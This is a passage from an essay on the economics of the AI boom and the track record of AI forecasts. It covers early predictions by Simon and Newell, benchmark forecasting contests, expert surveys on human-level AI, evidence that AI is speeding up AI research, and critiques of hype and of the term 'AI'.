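Some of the companies betting on other methods have nothing to sell, so they depend entirely on investors. They have raised enough to keep a small team going for years, but they might not be able to raise more when they need to test an idea on a large scale. A crash might send investors looking for alternatives if it were caused by disappointment with LLMs, but probably not if it were caused by high interest rates or too much debt. Disappointment with expert systems, for example, helped neural networks and probabilistic methods gain attention.

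Anthropic is in a stronger position. In the third quarter, its revenue nearly covered its operating expenses, which included $2 billion in non-cash charges for matching employees' donations. It had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. About half that amount, $70 billion, is due on its commitments within 12 months, according to AP's *Anthropic posts $17B quarterly revenue but losses continue in fresh IPO filing* (2026). Anthropic could survive a bad year, but its plans for much larger data centres depend on growth or investors.

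The five big data-centre companies could stop expanding and rely on income from their other businesses. That would protect them but hurt Nvidia, which earns 93% of its revenue from data centres, and it would slow any progress that depends on increasing computing power.

The boom of the 1980s was much smaller. Senator's figure of $1 billion for expert systems in 1985 would be about $3 billion today, less than 0.5% of what the five companies planned to spend in 2026. Research then depended more on government agencies and universities, and the universities kept most of their professors when the start-ups failed. Now companies build nearly all of the largest models, so a crash would directly reduce research on them. But today's models are easier to keep in use than expert systems were, because they have no hand-written rules to update.

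*Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* compares the boom with the telecommunications boom of the late 1990s. WorldCom, Global Crossing and many smaller companies failed, but the fibre-optic networks built in those years later carried much of the Internet's traffic. AI chips would lose their value sooner, since fibre can last for decades and newer chips quickly outperform old ones. The buildings and power connections would outlast the chips. After a crash, universities might be able to afford computing power that only companies can buy now, although the chips would still be better suited to the methods that companies had bought them for.

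## Have hype and forecasts erred in one direction?

Forecasts of AI progress, which investors in the present boom are betting on, have been wrong in both directions. Researchers at first expected human-level machines decades too soon, while recent forecasts of benchmark scores have more often underestimated progress. This pattern seems to fit the claim that AI is fast on narrow tests and slow on general intelligence, but it arises partly because a forecast of general AI can't be shown to be too late until general AI exists.

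### Early predictions of general AI

In 1958 Herbert Simon and Allen Newell predicted that within ten years a computer would be world chess champion, prove an important new theorem and write music that critics admired. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after the deadline.

Simon went further in 1960, predicting that in "much less than 25 years" machines would be technically able to take over "any and all human functions in organizations" (quoted by Thomas Haigh in Communications of the ACM). Twenty-five years later, in 1985, companies were paying knowledge engineers to write rules for expert systems that each did a single job.

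Haigh notes that people also made overoptimistic predictions about computer graphics, databases and scientific computing, and that these eventually came true. Simon's prediction about chess also came true, but the methods he promoted never came close to replacing people in general.

Other forecasters made similar mistakes. In 2012 Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala published an analysis of 95 predictions of when AI would reach human level. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports their finding that forecasters tend to place AGI 15 to 25 years ahead, whatever the year. Experts' predictions looked no different from those of non-experts, or from older predictions that had already failed. If forecasters always say "in 20 years", they predict AGI by 1980 when asked in 1960 and by 2020 when asked in 2000, so the date carries no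 information about progress. The evidence for this habit is limited, however, because the set of predictions is small.

The record is also biased because, until AGI arrives, a forecast of its date can be proved too early but not too late. A 1990 forecast of AGI in 2100 may be far too late, but nobody can know that yet. Forecasts of benchmark scores can be proved wrong in either direction, often within a year.

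### Forecasts of benchmark scores

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt's research group ran a contest in which professional forecasters predicted the best AI scores on four tests. One was MATH, a set of problems from mathematics competitions. The best system at the time scored 6.9%, and the forecasters expected 12.7% by 30 June 2022. *AI forecasting one year in* (Steinhardt, 2022) reports that the result was 50.3%. The forecasters also underestimated progress on MMLU, the exam in 57 subjects, and on a test of understanding video. They slightly overestimated progress on the fourth, which measures how well image-recognition systems cope with pictures altered to fool them.

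The size of the error on MATH was partly bad luck, because the 50.3% result came out on the day the forecasts closed. The contest's software also limited how much uncertainty people could express on some questions. But Steinhardt had separately paid a respected forecasting group, Samotsvety, about $2,500 for forecasts made without that limit. Samotsvety gave only about a one-in-four chance that the score would be above 50.3% even by 2026.

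Karnofsky (2025) collects similar cases in *AI Has Been Surprising for Years*. MATH's creators had predicted that existing methods would not reach human level on it. In early 2023 an economics professor bet that no AI would reliably get an A on his exam before 2029, and he conceded three months later when GPT-4 scored 73 out of 100. These cases show that experts can be far too cautious, but not how often, because Karnofsky was looking for surprises.

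A better check is to ask many people the same questions in advance and report every answer. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* does this for 421 people who made predictions for the end of 2025. The table compares some of their median forecasts with the results.

| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
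| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified (programming) | 88% | 80.9% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasts of test scores were fairly accurate, with errors in both directions. The score forecast for SWE-bench Verified may even have been impossible to reach honestly, since OpenAI later found that many of the benchmark's problems were faulty.

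These forecasters were unusually optimistic about AI. Half of them expected that by 2030 machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people. That half predicted the 2025 results no better than the rest. People who expect the same scores can also disagree about how much the scores matter, so skill at forecasting benchmarks does not show whose date for human-level AI is right.

Some detailed forecasts have overestimated the pace of progress. *AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, describes AI automating programming and then becoming superintelligent during 2027. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026), written by two of the scenario's authors, estimated that the quantities they had predicted for 2025 were moving at about 65% of the expected pace. They later raised the figure to about 75%, at which a year of predicted progress takes 16 months.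 Eli Lifland was too bold about AI as a whole, but he had earlier been much too cautious about one test. His forecast for the 2022 MATH score was even further below the result than those of the contest's forecasters.

### The surprises of 2026

In a 2025 survey that Sarma and colleagues describe, experts estimated the chance that by 2040 AI would solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous mathematical problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. A quarter of the experts put the chance at 81%, and another quarter put it at 30%.

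OpenAI released a solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that two months later, Levent Alpöge and Claude completed a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The proof runs to 17 million lines of Lean, and independent mathematicians confirmed it with several proof-checking programs. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week earlier, forecasters had still expected a proof in 2035.

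The more confident experts had given the event 2.7 times as much probability as the others (81% versus 30%), so the outcome counts in their favor. But it is only one event, and an expert who said 30% had not ruled it out.

Predictions of AI's own forecasting ability are another case. In autumn 2025 the statistician Nate Silver thought AI would need 10 to 15 years to match the best human forecasters, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one or two, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future*. By July 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* had found that AI had probably matched them on the institute's own benchmark. However, *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026), a review of contests on the forecasting website Metaculus, still puts professional forecasters ahead of AI. Silver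 was probably too cautious, but whether Cowen's prediction has already come true depends on the test.

### Predictions by AI leaders

Well-known figures in AI have often erred the other way when predicting what AI would do to jobs. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five public predictions by September 2026, and judged that four had failed:

- Geoffrey Hinton's prediction that AI would make radiologists obsolete by 2021
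- Dario Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025
- Elon Musk's that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025
- Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025

The one success was a forecast that AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. These five predictions are a poor sample because they were chosen for the attention they attracted, and someone could reasonably grade Altman's differently. But they fit podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's suggestion, which Epoch AI discusses, that models become more impressive as quickly as people with short timelines expect, but more useful only as quickly as people with long timelines expect.

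Revenue is the main evidence against Patel's suggestion. The combined revenue rate of the three companies in the survey grew about 4.8-fold in a year, nearly twice as much as optimistic forecasters had expected. Customers evidently found the models useful, even if the models were not replacing whole occupations.

### Expert dates for human-level AI

Katja Grace and colleagues have repeatedly surveyed AI researchers about when machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Sarma and colleagues report that the median researcher in 2022 gave a 50% chance of this happening by 2060. A year later, the median date had moved up to 2047.

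The exact dates depend heavily on wording. When the researchers were asked about the "full automation of labor" instead, their 2023 median was 2116, or 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the time it takes to put machines to work, but machines that could do every task should also be able to do nearly every job. The 13-year shift is more informative than either date because it comes from asking similar questions twice.

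When Sarma and colleagues wrote in early 2026, the 2023 survey was still the most recent large one. Its respondents had not seen reasoning models or the results of 2026. The respondents' date of 2047 was 24 years ahead, within the range that Armstrong and Sotala found in failed predictions.

In 2020, the median date for AGI on Metaculus, which combines forecasts from the public, was about 2070. By early 2026, it was about 2033. Metaculus uses an easier standard for AGI than the surveys do. A forecaster who expects to predict an earlier date next year should predict it now, so estimates that keep moving in one direction suggest that forecasters have been slow to react to the evidence.

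The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, has moved its forecasts both later and earlier. Late in 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known author, moved his estimate for AGI from about 2027 to about 2030. Then, in the group's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), he moved his median date for the full automation of programming from late 2029 to mid-2028.

The group made its biggest change in November. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all now think a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slow down. They define this as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will be able to automate all white-collar work before 2028.

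### Is AI speeding up AI research?

These short forecasts rest mainly on evidence that AI has begun to speed up its own development. METR used internal data from Anthropic to estimate that the company was progressing about twice as fast as in the past, though METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times. It guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. That matches 2^0.8 ≈ 1.7, a calculation in which speed-ups from different causes multiply. The same calculation for METR's range gives 1.2 to 2.4 times. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a 1.7-fold speed-up by November was less than 4% under even the group's most aggressive model.

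The group then extended several trends, most of which put the superhuman researcher between mid-2027 and mid-2028. A fuller model, in which better AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, gave February 2027. The agreement between these methods is weaker evidence than it looks, because most of them depend on METR's estimate or on what companies report about themselves. People can also badly misjudge how much AI helps them. In METR's early-2025 experiment, AI slowed programmers down, but they thought it had made them 20% faster.

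The other large companies have published figures that seem to disagree. OpenAI estimated in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that its agents completed without help 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given in October, up from 23% in March. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) that Google DeepMind had found no significant speed-up. AI wrote most of Google DeepMind's production code, but the company's internal index of model ability had risen at a steady rate.

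The companies may really differ, but they also measured different things. OpenAI counted completed tasks, while METR and Google DeepMind measured how quickly models were improving. If AI did 46% of a project instantly and people took as long as before on the rest, the project would take 54% of the original time. It would go at most 1.85 times as fast, and less than that if researchers had to wait for computing power. OpenAI's 46% also covers only tasks that researchers chose to hand over.

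Sarma and colleagues add that a field may need more automation just to maintain its pace. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, AI could write most of Google DeepMind's code without speeding up the company's progress.

The hardest part is deciding what caused an acceleration. Google DeepMind attributed one new model's above-trend score to more computing power and investment, while METR attributed most of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Outsiders can't easily check METR's judgement, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR's estimate also covers only well-specified tasks, so even if it is right, it doesn't show that AI is improving faster at open-ended work.

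### How promises change the pace

Forecasts can affect the progress they predict. Sociologists of expectations, including Harro van Lente and, in a 2006 review, Mads Borup and colleagues, study how this happens in science and technology. Researchers promise what a technology will do, which attracts money and people. Sponsors then treat the promise as a target, and the researchers have to deliver or lose support. Competitors join in because they fear falling behind, and their efforts make the promise more likely to come true.

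Moore's law is the standard example of a forecast that helped make itself true. Gordon Moore, a co-founder of Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling at regular intervals. Chip makers then planned around the trend, and each tried to keep up because it expected its rivals to. Sarma and colleagues quote Moore as calling the result "more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy".

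Pessimism can also be self-fulfilling. When Steinhardt's group released the MATH benchmark, at least one person told them it was pointless because the problems were far beyond what AI could do. If everyone had believed that, scores would probably have risen more slowly.

A promise can be self-fulfilling only if money and effort can produce what it describes. Chip makers knew how to keep shrinking components, but Simon's sponsors could not buy a method for general intelligence because nobody had one. Developers do know how to work towards a test score, which may be one reason why forecasts of scores have been more accurate than early forecasts of general AI.

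The theory also makes investment weaker evidence about the future. Sarma and colleagues point out that the companies spending most on AI often also make the boldest forecasts, so their spending doesn't independently confirm those forecasts. A company may also invest because it fears what would happen if a rival succeeded first, even if it thinks success is unlikely.

### The hype cycle

People often describe AI's ups and downs with the "hype cycle", a curve that Jackie Fenn of the research firm Gartner introduced in 1995. Excitement about a new technology rises to a "peak of inflated expectations", falls into a "trough of disillusionment", and recovers as people learn what the technology is good for.

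The curve is weak evidence about AI because it has no units and no fixed timescale. A commentator can call any fall in enthusiasm the trough and any later rise the recovery. In 2024, The Economist traced breakthrough technologies and estimated that perhaps a fifth go through the whole sequence. Six in ten of those that fall into the trough never come out. The AI winter and the later boom resemble the curve, but the winter followed disappointment with expert systems and the boom came from neural networks, a different technology.

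### Is "AI" a marketing term?

Some critics think the name "artificial intelligence" is itself hype. Bender (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, argues that it was a marketing term from the start. John McCarthy and three colleagues introduced it in a funding proposal for a summer project in 1956. They needed one label for a varied collection of problems and wanted to distance themselves from the neighbouring field of cybernetics.

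Bender thinks the label "AI" still misleads people. It covers chess programs, chatbots, systems that predict protein shapes, and software that supposedly identifies criminals from their faces. Grouping them suggests that one flexible technology does all these things, so people impressed by a fluent chatbot may trust a useless face scanner. She also thinks chatbots mislead people because people habitually imagine a mind behind any fluent text. In 1966 people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their statements into questions.

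She is right that success in one kind of AI is weak evidence about another. But her claim that the various systems are all purpose-built does not fit the leading LLMs, since a single model can translate, write programs and prove theorems. People may overrate a conversation with an LLM because they imagine a mind behind it, but that can't explain why a proof-checking program accepts an LLM's proof.

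A marketing promise can also be too modest. The companies' revenue in 2025 exceeded enthusiasts' forecasts, and the score on the MATH benchmark in June 2022 was already close to what forecasters had expected for 2025. Simon and Newell were promoting their field when they predicted that a computer would prove an important theorem. Computers have since done so, though decades after the deadline.
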